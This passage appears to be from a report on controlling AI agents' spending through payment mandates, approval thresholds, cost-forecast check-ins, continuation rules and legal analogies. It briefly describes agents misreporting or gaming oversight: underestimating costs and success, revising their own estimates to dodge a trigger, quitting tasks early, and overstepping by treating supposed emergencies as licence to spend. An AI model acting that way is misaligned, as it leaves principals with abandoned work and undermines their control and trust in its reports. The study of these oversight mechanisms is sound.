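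In an example from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the open mandate allows a payment of up to $200 to one merchant and expires after an hour. The agent uses it to pay $199. The protocol recommends the shortest expiry that leaves enough time for the task.

A payment mandate can also limit total spending. If a person allows repeated payments of up to $50 each and sets a budget of $200, an agent trying to make twenty $49 purchases will fail at the fifth, because it would bring the total to $245. The budget applies to only one mandate, so a person who signs five of them has agreed to spend up to $1,000. AP2 defines the limit on each payment as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition is 100.50, which looks like dollars. Developers need to check the units, because confusing cents with dollars would make the limit a hundred times too high or too low.

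For subscriptions, the mandate states how often the agent may pay, from daily to annually. The maximum number of payments, the budget and the expiry date are all optional. A monthly mandate with none of these has no end, so the person should set at least one.

Under AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the condition listing the permitted items also prohibits the agent from dividing them among several orders. The protocol lets a merchant that can't tell whether an offer satisfies the conditions return an error that brings the person back to confirm the purchase, even if the price is well within the limit.

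The signature proves that the person agreed to the conditions, but not that they thought about them. People may also be reluctant to commit. In Yan's experiment, 31 of the 35 people who set rules in advance chose "ask" for spending money. But their only other options were to allow all spending or none, and people may find "up to $200 at this shop before midnight" easier to accept.

### When nobody answers

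In the contract review, the agent needed approval for a $30 licence to read scanned contracts, because the company's threshold was $25. Suppose half of the 400 contracts are scans, and the agent asks for the licence at 6 p.m. on a Friday. It can wait for an answer, let the request lapse, or look for a cheaper alternative.

Waiting for an answer is safest for the money, and the agent can review the 200 readable contracts in the meantime. But if no other work remains, the delay adds to the cost of the review. In the earlier data migration, locked accounts cost the company $10 an hour. A 63-hour wait would raise *k* from $3 to $633, and the formula would then give an approval threshold of $90,000. Nobody should let an agent spend that much alone over a weekend, so the company should name a second person who can answer requests. The price may also change while the agent waits, so an approval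 should include a maximum price and an expiry date.

If the request lapses after a fixed time, the agent treats the lack of an answer as a refusal. It then has to finish without the licence, which leaves 200 contracts, half the total, unread. That is acceptable only if its report lists those contracts and repeats the request. Otherwise the agent has abandoned part of the task on its own. Some software ends the run instead. When Anthropic's automated check blocks Claude Code three times in a row or 20 times in total, the agent asks the user what to do, but if it is running with no way to ask anyone, the process stops. The unfinished work then causes the same problems as any other killed run.

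Buying a cheaper substitute that needs no approval keeps the task moving and can be the right choice. But a $20 program may misread the scans, so the finished review could look complete but miss the clause the company wanted to find. If the agent then buys a second $20 program to correct the first, it has spent more than the licence would have cost. The agent should use a substitute only if it meets the task's requirements, and should report the change. The software should add the price to the running total.

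Letting the agent go ahead because nobody objected would be worse than having no threshold, since a request that nobody reads has a *d* of zero and the company gets the delay without any protection. If the company knows on Friday afternoon that some of the contracts are scans, it can approve the likely purchase before everyone goes home, for example up to $40 for scanning software from one seller, valid until Monday morning.

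## Requiring a check-in when the projected cost exceeds the estimate

A check-in trigger requires an agent to check in when its projected total cost passes a set multiple of the original estimate, much as some contracts require a builder to warn the client of an overrun. It can act before the agent has spent the money, whereas a hard cap stops the agent only afterward. It can also catch spending that an approval threshold misses, such as four hundred model calls that are each too cheap to need approval.

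The projected total cost is *S* + *R*, where *S* is the spending so far and *R* is the current estimate of what remains. A meter measures *S*, so only *R* is a forecast. As the run goes on, *S* makes up more of the total and the projection becomes more reliable, but less money is left to save. Both parts should include committed costs, such as the remaining rent on a server.

### Three ways to project the total

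The simplest projection is a straight line, like the one that gave $200 for the contract review. This works when a task divides into similar parts and somebody knows how many there are, but a software repair usually meets neither condition.

The straight-line projection also underestimates the total cost when the agent's history keeps growing. Halfway through the earlier 100-step example, it gives about two-thirds of the true total with caching and about half without.

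Another way to project the cost is to ask the agent for a range. The agent can account for things a straight-line projection ignores, such as three tests that still fail. In Lin and colleagues' warehouse simulation, the agents' estimates were usually closer than straight-line projections for storage space, especially early in a run, but for money the straight-line projections were often just as good. The simulation has a fixed number of turns, which suits a straight-line projection better than most real tasks would.

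The third way is a statistical forecast, in which ordinary software learns from past runs and revises its prediction as the agent works.

### A forecast that learns from past runs

*TokenCast* describes such a forecast. The software divides a run into segments of one or more model calls and describes each segment by three numbers:

- *n*, the number of calls
- *g*, the growth in the text that the model reads at each call
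- *b*, the tokens used beyond *n* readings of the text as it stood when the segment began

When segment B follows segment A, every call in B rereads whatever A added. The combined segment therefore has *n*ₐ + *n*ᵦ calls, a growth of *g*ₐ + *g*ᵦ, and a remainder of *b*ₐ + *b*ᵦ + *n*ᵦ*g*ₐ. If the agent opens a 6,000-token file in segment A and segment B has 20 calls, rereading the file adds 120,000 tokens to B. A forecast based on the average cost per call so far would miss this increase.

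The software predicts these numbers for the next segment and for the rest of the run, then combines them. It also predicts the remaining cost directly, and a final step uses both predictions to produce the forecast. The predictions come from LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, so they need no extra calls to a language model. Useful inputs include the length of the latest request, the number of unfinished items on the agent's to-do list and the number of calls without progress.

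The researchers tested the software on 11,712 recorded runs of 240 tasks by six models and compared it with four other methods. Three (TRAIL, EGTP and TIE) were designed to predict the length of a single reply, so the researchers had to adapt them to whole runs. The fourth was Bai and colleagues' method of asking the model, which makes it the most useful comparison. The table gives the average error for GPT-5.4 as a percentage of the average amount to be predicted.

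| Tasks | Total cost, before the start: statistical forecast | Total cost, before the start: asking the model | Remaining cost, during the run: statistical forecast | Remaining cost, during the run: asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.3% | 32.0% | 27.9% | 44.0% |
| Questions that need searches (Search-R1) | 63.9% | 69.0% | 55.7% | 76.6% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 15.8% | 14.6% | 15.4% | 20.8% |
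| Questions about long documents (LongBench-v2) | 4.2% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 7.2% |

Before a task starts, the software has little or no advantage. Its error, averaged over all the models and sets of tasks, was 2.2 per cent higher than the best competing method's. Once calls had finished and it could revise its forecast, its error was 27.8 per cent lower. A check-in trigger depends on this kind of revision, but an average error of 28 per cent on software repairs is still large.

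The software also gives a range that should contain the true remaining cost 90 per cent of the time. In repeated runs by GPT-5.4, the software's ranges contained the true cost 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the model's own ranges. This was partly because the software's ranges were wider, averaging 379,000 tokens compared with 232,000.

A principal needs records of similar tasks to use this method. On a kind of task that was missing from its training data, the software's error during the run was 47 per cent higher than that of the model's own estimates. After training on 20 tasks of the new kind, it was 15 per cent lower. Until a principal has such records, it will have to use a straight-line projection or the agent's own range.

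The researchers also replayed 288 software repairs under seven token budgets, stopping each run when the tokens it had used plus the tokens it was forecast to need exceeded the budget. On average, this used 21.3 per cent fewer tokens than a plain cap at the same budget. The saving was 34.6 per cent with the tightest budget and 7.8 per cent with the loosest. Just as many runs reached their recorded end as under the plain cap, but the replay did not measure whether those runs had solved the task.

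Asking the model for a forecast after every call cost more than it saved. The questions used an average of 166,000 tokens per run, raising the total to about 40 per cent more than the plain cap, and fewer runs finished. If a principal relies on the agent's own range, the software should ask for it only occasionally, for example after each stage of the work.

### How well agents forecast their own costs

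Lin and colleagues ran the most detailed test of agents' own ranges, using GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments. The first, Sokoban, is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with a limit of 2,500 tokens. In the second, Search-R1, the agent answers questions that need several searches, with a limit of 3,500 tokens. In the third, it does software repairs from SWE-bench, with up to 160 turns. In the fourth, the Warehouse simulation mentioned above, it runs an electronics supplier for about half a year.

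Each model first worked through the tasks without having to estimate its costs. The researchers then showed the model the record of a run up to a certain turn, with a summary of what it had used, and asked for a lower and upper bound on the remaining cost. The model could instead answer that the task could no longer be completed within the budget. The researchers could check every answer against the rest of the run, which the model could not see.

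In each of the four environments, all five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Weaker models tended to be more optimistic than stronger ones.

The ranges were also unreliable on runs that succeeded. On software repairs, the share of ranges that contained the true remaining cost went from 6.5 per cent for Qwen3-235B to 44.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 Instant. The highest share in any setting was 50.2 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Warehouse. GPT-5.2 Instant had the best ranges on software repairs but completed fewer repairs than the two Claude models and Gemini, so a principal can't assume that the most capable agent is also the best forecaster.

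When the models declared a task impossible, they usually did so late in the run. On runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found similar optimism about success. Some agents that succeeded on 22 per cent of tasks predicted a success rate of 77 per cent. Their predictions matched the results best when the researchers told them to look for bugs in the work. Whoever asks an agent for a cost range could likewise ask it what might still go wrong.

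### What happens if software stops the run at the alarm

Even a late alarm can save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that automatically stopping each run the first time the model declared it impossible would have saved between 28 and 64 per cent of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because false alarms would have stopped some runs that went on to succeed.

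| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | False alarms in Warehouse | False alarms elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 176 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 50 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 69 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 61 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 189 | 1 |

About 97 per cent of the false alarms came from Warehouse, the only environment with committed costs. On software repairs, no model raised a false alarm in its 512 checks, but the alarm would have stopped only 44 of the 125 failed repairs.

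The published false-abort rates for Warehouse, 3.9 to 14.8 per cent, are probably too low. They are described as shares of the checks on successful runs, but each is calculated from about 1,280 checks, or ten on each of the 128 runs, including the 64 that the researchers set up to fail. Counting only checks on the 64 successful runs would double the rates to between 8 and 30 per cent. With ten checks per run, GPT-5.2 Instant's 176 false alarms would have stopped at least 18 of those runs.

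### What training improved

A model can learn to judge whether a task is still possible. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on recorded Sokoban runs labelled with the correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 25.5 per cent to about 90 per cent on a test in which half the cases were possible. This gain overstates how much the model's judgement improved, because part of what it learned was the answer format. Always giving the same answer would have scored 50 per cent, so the untrained model must often have failed to answer in the right form.

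Ranges improved less. Before training, they contained the true remaining cost in 10.5 per cent of cases where the task was possible. Training on correct answers, and then with rewards for narrow, accurate ranges, raised this coverage to 47 per cent, with the midpoint typically off by 28 per cent. Training on very wide ranges raised coverage above 90 per cent, but the midpoint was then off by about 170 per cent. With rewards alone, the model learned to call every task impossible.

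Results varied between tasks. In Warehouse, the trained model's cost ranges contained the true cost 78.5 per cent of the time. On software repairs, accuracy reached only 28.9 per cent, and no range contained the true cost. A model trained on one kind of task kept between 17 and 36 per cent of its score on another. Like a statistical forecast, this training needs records of the kind of work the agent will do.

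### Why a replay is weaker than a live test

Researchers can tell from a replay whether stopping at the alarm would have been a mistake, because the recorded run continued past it. This is an advantage over a live test, where they can't see what a stopped run would have done next.

In a replay, the model's answer doesn't affect the run. In a live run, an agent that has just estimated that it needs three times its budget might change its approach, and one that knows an alarm will end its work might raise it more or less often. Asking for an estimate also uses tokens and lengthens the history. Lin and colleagues chose the replay partly to keep the cost of estimating separate from the cost of the task, and left live estimation to later work, so their savings don't include the cost of asking.

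Warehouse is especially far from a live task. The agent first ran the business for profit. The researchers then chose a cash target and spending limits for each run, which the agent had either met or missed. An agent that had known its target from the start would have planned for it.

The models are also older than current ones and ran with reasoning turned off or set low. Newer models that reason for longer may forecast better, but that would need a separate test.

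### Asking instead of stopping

A false alarm that triggers a check-in takes a few minutes of the principal's time, but one that automatically stops the run may lose the whole task. At the earlier figures of $3 for a person's attention and $60 for a finished task, stopping automatically makes a false alarm twenty times as expensive. The agent's alarm should therefore trigger a check-in, and the principal should decide whether to stop the run.

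Automatic stopping is easier to justify when a separate monitor has a good record on the same kind of work. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to recognise likely failures from an agent's most recent steps. They set its threshold using successful runs, so that it would rarely stop a run that would have succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, it kept 99 per cent of the successful runs and lowered the cost per success by 4.5 per cent. The saving reached 31 per cent on a more expensive set of repairs, and 48 per cent with a different base model.

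*Continue or Restart?* (2026) points out that stopping a run gives up any success that would have come later. It also notes that an early warning can mislead if it reflects only the difficulty of the task. The monitor could have predicted that difficulty before the agent spent anything, and the difficulty alone doesn't show how the current attempt is going.

Because agents are optimistic about cost, software outside the model should calculate the projected total from metered spending and start the check-in itself, rather than rely on the agent to raise an alarm. Optimistic forecasts can then delay the check-in but not prevent it. Suppose the estimate is $4, the trigger is $12 and the run is heading for $20. With an accurate forecast, the check-in happens at the start. If the agent always forecasts half the true remaining cost, the projection is *S* + (20 − *S*)/2, where *S* is the amount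 spent so far, and it reaches $12 when the agent has spent $4. If the agent always forecasts that it is about to finish, the projection equals *S*, and the check-in happens at $12, with $8 still left to save.

*Concordat* (2026) describes software with a meter of this kind. The software counts tokens and tool calls itself but has no model prices, so the developer's program has to add the dollar amounts. The model can request a step that needs a person's consent, but only an approver outside the model can give that consent. An early version kept running after the dollar budget was spent, so such software needs testing too.

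The meter can also trigger a check-in when the agent has spent a set amount, say half the estimate, without finishing any part of the work. This would catch a repeated error long before the agent's total spending looks unusual.

A cost trigger won't catch an agent that stops too early. In the software tasks of *Multi-step SWE* (2026), only 12 per cent of failed attempts came within five minutes of the time limit. In another 26 per cent, the agent reported specific failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, typically with 66 minutes left. Successful and failed attempts at the same step took about the same time, so looking for unusually short runs wouldn't have identified the failures either.

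### Where to set the trigger

In the example workload, which has a median cost of $4, the share of runs that cost more than *t* dollars is 1 − Φ(ln(*t*/4)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A trigger set at *t* dollars will fire in about that share of runs if the projections are accurate.

| Trigger | Estimate of $2 | Estimate of $4 (the median) | Estimate of $6.59 (the mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
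| 1.5 times the estimate | 61% | 34% | 18% |
| 3 times the estimate | 34% | 14% | 5% |
| 5 times the estimate | 18% | 5% | 2% |

The accuracy of the estimate matters as much as the multiple. An estimate that is too low causes unnecessary check-ins. For example, if the agent estimates $2 and the trigger is 1.5 times that, it will have to check in with the principal on most runs, including many that cost less than the median. If the agent's forecast during the run is too low, the check-in will come late. Software should store the estimate where the agent can't revise it, or the agent could keep raising it along with the cost and never reach the trigger.

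The value of a check-in, relative to its cost, depends on what the principal might do in response. If a finished task is worth $60, few principals would refuse to let spending reach $6, so asking at that point achieves little. The main benefit is catching endless loops before they reach the hard cap. The next table assumes, as before, that 2 per cent of runs are loops and that the cap is $45. It also assumes that each check-in costs $3 and takes place when actual spending reaches the trigger, and that the principal recognises every loop and lets the other runs continue.

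| Trigger | Runs that check in | Cost of asking, per run started | Saved on loops, per run started | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 (1.5 times) | 36% | $1.07 | $0.78 | −$0.29 |
| $12 (3 times) | 15% | $0.46 | $0.66 | +$0.20 |
| $20 (5 times) | 7% | $0.22 | $0.50 | +$0.28 |

With the $20 trigger, each loop costs $25 less than it would at the cap. Since 2 per cent of runs loop, this saves an average of 50 cents per run. About 7.3 per cent of runs check in, which costs an average of 22 cents per run. If an answer cost only 50 cents, the three triggers would have net gains of 60, 58 and 46 cents per run, and the lowest trigger would be the best. An answer may cost that little for someone who is already watching the agent. For anyone else the higher triggers are safer, since frequent check-ins would probably wear down a principal's attention as frequent approval requests do.

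A trigger at five times the median can be too low for work whose costs vary more. It would fire in 14 per cent of runs if costs varied as much as the single requests recorded by Zhu and colleagues, and in 25 per cent if they varied as much as the whole sessions. A principal with enough records could choose the share of runs worth asking about, such as one in twenty, and set the trigger at the cost that only that share exceeds.

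Projections can also jump briefly. *TokenCast* describes GPT-5.4 repairing xarray, a library for handling scientific data. The forecast before the start was about 195,000 tokens. After the fourteenth call, a compatibility problem stopped the agent from reproducing the fault, and the forecast rose to 282,000. One call later the agent had worked around the problem, and the forecast fell to 252,000. The run ended at 243,000. A trigger at 1.4 times the estimate would have interrupted the agent over a problem that it solved in the next step. Requiring two or three high projections in a row avoids this, but it delays the check-in by a few calls. That delay is unnecessary once actual spending has passed the trigger.

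After a check-in, the amount the principal approves should replace the old estimate. Otherwise the projection stays above the trigger, and the agent has to ask again at every step.

### What the agent should report

A check-in is only useful if the principal can make a decision from it. The report should contain:

- the spending so far, taken from the meter, and how much of the work is finished
- the projected total as a range, next to the original estimate
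- the cause of the overrun
- two or three options with their prices, including stopping
- what will happen if nobody replies

The cause of an overrun often matters more than its size. In another run from *TokenCast*, Qwen3.8-27B had to answer a question about a long document and save the answer in a file. It found the answer in its first call but couldn't create the file because one with the same name already existed. It then made five more calls to inspect the file, replace it and check the result. Each call reread about 130,000 tokens of the document, so a job that could have ended at 131,000 tokens used 787,000. After the first call, the forecast had risen from 526,000 to 835,000. A principal who saw only those forecasts might conclude that the question was hard, but one who knew that only the file remained could take the answer and end the run.

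Similar cases may be common, since *Termination Lag* (2026) reports that coding agents find a solution early but keep working after they have it. The agent should therefore report whether it already has a usable result.

For the contract review, suppose the overrun comes from long amendments attached to half of the contracts. After 90 contracts, the agent might write:

> I have paused the contract review because it will cost much more than the $50 estimate. I have checked 90 of the 400 contracts for $45, and checking them all would probably bring the total to between $175 and $235. The estimate allowed 12.5 cents per contract, but about half of the contracts have long amendments and cost about 80 cents each to check, while the others cost about 20 cents. You could (1) raise the $150 cap to $235 and have me check everything, for $130 to $190 more; (2) have me check the other 310 contracts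 without their amendments, for $55 to $75 more, which would miss any clause that an amendment added or removed; or (3) end the review here and have me list the 310 unchecked contracts, for about $2 more. If you don't reply, the review will stay paused and I won't spend anything more. My notes on the first 90 contracts are in the shared folder. Restarting after a long pause would cost about 50 cents.

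The agent should say what each choice would leave out. The second option looks like a bargain at $55 to $75, but a company that needs the current wording of every contract would be paying for an unreliable answer. The ranges also need as much care as the original estimate. If the agent's forecasts are usually too low, software can use its past errors to widen the ranges before the principal sees them. Otherwise, the company may approve $190 and receive a second check-in a few days later.

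## Deciding whether an over-budget task continues, and who may decide

A principal who receives a check-in has to decide whether the rest of the task is worth paying for. Nothing can recover the money already spent, so the decision depends on what the remaining work would cost and what it would probably achieve.

### The continuation rule

The principal should let the agent continue if

*p* × *V* > *R*,

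where *p* is the chance that the agent will succeed, *V* is the value of the finished result and *R* is the expected remaining cost.

Suppose a task is worth $60 if it succeeds and was estimated to cost $10. The agent has spent $15 and expects to need another $9. If the chance of success is 70 per cent, continuing brings in $42 on average for that $9, so the principal should continue. At 10 per cent, it brings in only $6, so the principal should stop. The break-even chance is 9/60, or 15 per cent, regardless of the $15 already spent.

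A sunk cost is money that no decision can recover. A principal who takes it into account may continue or stop a task when they shouldn't. Continuing with a 10 per cent chance of success, so that the $15 already spent isn't wasted, loses another $3 on average. If the chance is 70 per cent, stopping because the task has passed its estimate gives up an average gain of $33. Continuing at 70 per cent would be right even if the agent had already spent $70, more than the result is worth, because it would reduce the loss from $70 to an average of $37.

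Past spending is evidence about *p*. In the example workload, endless loops make up 2 per cent of all runs, about 18 per cent of those still going at $15, and over 70 per cent of those still going at $45. A principal who sees a lot of spending and no progress should therefore expect a lower chance of success.

This matters most when an agent repeatedly asks for the same amount. An agent that always expects to need another $9 would pass the test at every check-in, however much it had spent. If it has already spent an extra $9 and now requests $9 more, its forecasts are evidently unreliable, and the principal should lower *p* and raise *R* before deciding. If the principal keeps approving the requests, the hard cap still limits total spending.

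The agent's own figures need similar treatment the first time, since agents tend to be too optimistic about success. If an agent estimates a 70 per cent chance of success but the true chance is 20 per cent, continuing brings in $12 on average, only slightly more than the forecast remaining cost of $9. If the remaining cost is also twice the forecast, at $18, the principal should stop.

A small test can be worth paying for even when funding the rest of the task isn't. In the 10 per cent case, suppose the first $1 of the remaining $9 would show for certain whether the agent's approach works. The principal can approve that dollar and release the other $8 only if the test succeeds. Nine times in ten the task ends after the test, and otherwise the further $8 produces a result worth $60. The average gain is 0.1 × ($60 − $8) − $1 = $4.20, whereas approving all $9 at once loses $3 on average.

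### Partial results and the cost of stopping

So far, stopping has cost nothing and left the principal with nothing. Let *W* be the value of what the principal would have after stopping, and *C* the cost of stopping, such as cleaning up a half-finished change. If *W* and *C* would be the same after a failed attempt to finish, continuing gives the principal *V* with chance *p* and *W* − *C* otherwise, less the remaining cost. Stopping gives *W* − *C* straight away. Continuing is better if

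*p* × (*V* − *W* + *C*) > *R*.

If the unfinished work is worth $40 and *C* is zero, finishing adds $20. With a 70 per cent chance of success, that is $14 on average, so the remaining $9 is still worth spending. If the unfinished work is worth $50, finishing adds $7 on average, which is less than $9, so the principal should accept the work as it is. The same calculation works when somebody else could do the job. If an employee could produce the $60 result for $20, *W* is $40 even if the agent has nothing usable to hand over.

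A high cost of stopping can justify finishing a task that nobody wants any more. In the earlier data migration, stopping the run left an engineer with $400 of cleanup work, while finishing would have cost $41. Even if the new database were worth nothing, the company should have continued as long as the chance of success was above about 10 per cent.

The agent can usually estimate *p*, *R* and *C* better than the principal, who is usually the better judge of *V* and *W*. Neither can apply the rule alone, so there is good reason for the agent to report its estimates and the principal to decide. People who hire contractors face the same difficulty, and their contracts often specify in advance who must raise a problem, who may stop the work and who pays.

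### How three legal rules divide the decision

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Limitation of Cost* (1984) is a clause for contracts under which the US government reimburses a supplier's costs. It is still in the March 2026 edition of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The two sides agree on an estimated cost, and the contractor promises its best efforts to finish within it. The contractor must give written notice in two situations:

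- when it expects its costs so far, plus those of the next 60 days, to exceed 75 per cent of the estimate
- when it expects the total to be greater, or substantially less, than the estimate

Each notice must include a revised estimate of the total. (A contract can change the 60 days to between 30 and 90, and the 75 per cent to as much as 85.)

Once spending reaches the estimate, the government doesn't have to pay more and the contractor doesn't have to continue. That changes only if the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract, raises the estimate in writing and states a new total. Encouragement from anyone else has no effect. Even an official order to change the work doesn't raise the estimate unless it includes a statement raising it. A contractor that continues without an answer may have to cover the extra costs itself, though it can usually recover them if the officer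 later raises the estimate.

The notice at 75 per cent is useful because it needs only a short forecast. In the contract review, 75 per cent of the $50 estimate is $37.50. If the agent had to forecast its spending over the next 20 contracts, which cost about $10, it would warn the company after 55 contracts, when it had spent $27.50. An agent that wrongly believed it was about to finish would still have to warn the company by the time it had spent $37.50.

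The duty to report unusually low spending is less obvious, but it could help people notice abandoned tasks. In *Agent in a Bottle*, the run that answered 49 of about 2.6 million items used roughly 1 per cent of its budget. A rule requiring an explanation for such low spending would have drawn attention to it.

Germany's civil code, in the translation published by the Federal Ministry of Justice, has a different rule for work based on an estimate that the contractor hasn't guaranteed. Under section 649, a contractor that expects to exceed the estimate substantially must notify the customer without undue delay. The customer may then end the contract and pay only for the work done so far, plus any expenses not included in the price for that work. Customers can also end such a contract without an expected overrun at any time before completion, but they normally still owe the full price, minus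 what the contractor saves or earns elsewhere.

The code doesn't define "substantially". Handwerkskammer Frankfurt-Rhein-Main's *Kostenvoranschlag* (2025), guidance from a chamber of skilled trades, suggests a threshold of about 15 to 20 per cent, or up to 25 per cent in exceptional cases. The customer has to accept smaller overruns. Agents' costs vary too much for that threshold. In the example workload, 43 per cent of runs cost more than 1.2 times the median.

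A contractor that gives late notice of an overrun may owe the customer damages, according to *Kostenvoranschlag*, from the German chamber of commerce IHK Ostwestfalen. Austria's civil code (ABGB) is stricter. Under section 1170a, a contractor that does not promptly report a considerable and unavoidable overrun loses any claim to payment for the extra work.

Under section 9884.9 of the California Business and Professions Code, a car repairer can't charge more than the written estimate unless the customer agrees after the repairer has found the estimate too low and before it does the extra work. Open-ended permission given when the customer drops off the car would not meet that condition. The California Bureau of Automotive Repair also requires the repairer to describe the extra parts and labour and give a revised total. If the customer agrees by telephone, the repairer has to write down the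 time, the name of the person who agreed and the additional cost.

Under another California rule, Business and Professions Code section 9794, a repairperson who gave an estimate in good faith doesn't have to finish the job at that price if it needs unforeseen work and the customer won't pay for it.

| Rule | Who may stop | Who pays for work above the estimate | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
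| US Limitation of Cost clause | The contractor, once costs reach the estimate | The contractor, unless the contracting officer raises the estimate | No more money |
| German civil code, section 649 | The customer | The customer, though the contractor may owe damages for late notice | The contract continues |
| California car repair law | The customer, by refusing consent | The repairer, if it did the work without consent | No consent, so no extra charge |

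If nobody answers an agent's request to exceed its budget, the agent should not treat the silence as approval. This is how the American rules work. The German rule lets costs rise until the customer objects, which is tolerable when a builder who hides an overrun may have to pay for it, but an agent has no liability for overspending.

### Why an agent isn't a contractor

The contracts work largely because the contractor can lose money. A US government contractor that forgets to give notice may have to pay for the extra work itself, so it has a strong reason to watch its costs. An agent has no money of its own, and the model provider charges the principal for every token, whether or not the principal agreed to the overrun.

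A contractor who exceeds an estimate without the customer's consent risks not being paid. An agent doesn't face that risk, so a hard cap has to limit its spending instead. A company that sells an agent's work could face the same risk as a contractor if it couldn't charge customers more than its estimate without their consent. It would then have the same reason as a car repairer to forecast carefully.

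The contractor's freedom to stop when spending reaches the estimate doesn't transfer well to agents either. It protects the contractor from working unpaid, and an agent needs no such protection. An agent with that freedom could abandon the task unilaterally. It should instead stop spending and wait for the principal to decide whether to end the task.

Under the American clause, a contractor whose costs have passed the estimate does not even have to do the work of closing down a terminated contract. A government that wants an orderly ending therefore has to include the cost of closing down in the estimate, just as a principal has to reserve part of the budget for winding down.

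### Budgets for managers who want more money

Like AI agents, a company's managers spend someone else's money, so in some ways they are a closer comparison than contractors. Suppose a division's manager knows how much the division could usefully invest, but headquarters doesn't. If the manager likes running a bigger division, headquarters can't simply ask the manager how much money the division needs.

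*The Capital Budgeting Process* (Harris and Raviv, 1996) explains company budgets as a response to scattered information and conflicting incentives. Headquarters sets a spending limit, lets managers ask for more, and audits some of the requests. Without the limit, managers would spend too much. If the limit could never rise, the divisions with the best opportunities would get too little money. If headquarters granted every request without checking, every manager would ask for more.

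Headquarters needn't audit every request for a higher limit. Suppose, as a simplified example, that some divisions can usefully spend $10 million and others $40 million. Headquarters gives each a limit of $20 million. When a manager asks for more, headquarters audits the division one time in three and grants exactly what it can usefully spend. Otherwise it grants $25 million without an audit.

A manager who can usefully spend only $10 million gets $20 million by staying quiet. Asking gives a one-in-three chance of $10 million and a two-in-three chance of $25 million, which also averages $20 million, so this manager gains nothing by asking. A manager with $40 million of good projects gets $30 million on average by asking, and so will ask. Headquarters learns which divisions have good projects while paying for few audits.

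Under this arrangement, the weaker division gets $20 million when it should have $10 million, and the stronger one usually gets $25 million when it should have $40 million. Harris and Raviv's model likewise produces too much investment where capital is unproductive and too little where it is productive. A principal who uses caps and check-ins should expect similar errors, with overspending on some easy tasks and some valuable ones ending too soon.

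*Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (Harris and Raviv, 1998) examines when headquarters should let managers make spending decisions. Delegation saves the cost of investigating proposals, so companies should delegate more when investigations are expensive. This assumes that the manager wants roughly what headquarters wants. *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets* (Malenko, 2011) finds that, under certain conditions, the best system gives the manager a spending account that headquarters tops up over time. The manager decides alone on projects below a set size and pays for them from the account. This resembles a wallet with a balance, combined with an approval threshold.

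These models assume a manager who always wants more. An agent may also give up too early, in which case it never makes a request that the principal could audit. The principal should therefore audit a sample of cheap, apparently finished runs as well as requests for more money. The threat of an audit may not influence an agent, since its next budget may not matter to it and it may not even remember the last one. Audits are still useful because they show the principal how accurate the agent's forecasts and reports are.

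### What developers tell their models

A model maker's general instructions fill some of the gaps that a principal's rules leave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's published guide to how its models should behave. When instructions are incomplete, OpenAI expects an agent to fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its real-world effects. When instructions from OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict, a framework called the Chain of Command determines which ones apply. It would apply if a developer set a $20 budget and a user told the agent to spare no expense.

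OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to identify actions that depend heavily on its assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. That a company would pay $200 for a review it expected to cost $50 is clearly such an assumption. The *Model Spec* also lists staying within bounds and expressing uncertainty as ways to reduce mistakes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

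"As appropriate" leaves the model to judge when a question is worth the interruption. Two models could both follow the guide and ask at very different points, so a principal who wants a check-in at $30 has to say so. Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code not to work around a refusal is more specific, but it applies only after something has blocked the agent. Like an advisory budget, either kind of instruction works only if the model follows it.

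### When the principal can't be reached

All of this assumes that somebody will answer, so the second person who can approve purchases could also decide on overruns. California's repair law lets customers name such a person in writing when they first authorise the work, but that person cannot be the repairer, an insurer involved in the claim or anyone acting for either. Similarly, neither the agent nor another agent working for it should be able to approve its overrun.

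If the second person is also asleep, section 665 of the German civil code offers a sensible order of steps. Someone who has agreed to handle a matter for another person may depart from that person's instructions if the circumstances suggest that the person would approve. They must first report the situation and wait for a decision, unless waiting would be dangerous. The code also lets someone handling a matter without pay give it up at any time, but without a compelling reason they must leave the other person able to make other arrangements, or pay for the damage.

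In the contract review, waiting does no harm, so the agent should wait. The data migration is harder, because pausing over the weekend would leave accounts locked, which would cost $630. Finishing the half-completed batch would cost about $1, and checking that no accounts were still locked would cost about $2.

The argument for letting the agent spend that $3 is strong, because the company would almost certainly agree if anyone could ask it and the sum is tiny compared with the harm. The argument doesn't cover spending $41 to finish the migration, since $3 is enough to stop the damage and the remaining batches can wait for Monday.

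The argument against letting an agent exceed its cap in an emergency is that it may misjudge what counts as one. With that permission, the vending-machine agent that complained to the FBI might have spent the rest of its money on an emergency that didn't exist. Outsiders could also invent emergencies, for example by emailing the agent that a price will double at midnight. The exception would also make the cap only advisory, because the agent could exceed it whenever it thought best.

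A small, separate allowance avoids most of these problems. Software could release up to $5 after the agent has tried both contacts, but only for actions on a list, such as unlocking accounts or cancelling rented servers. The allowance is part of the hard cap, so it doesn't raise the limit on total spending. The agent has to account for the money afterwards.

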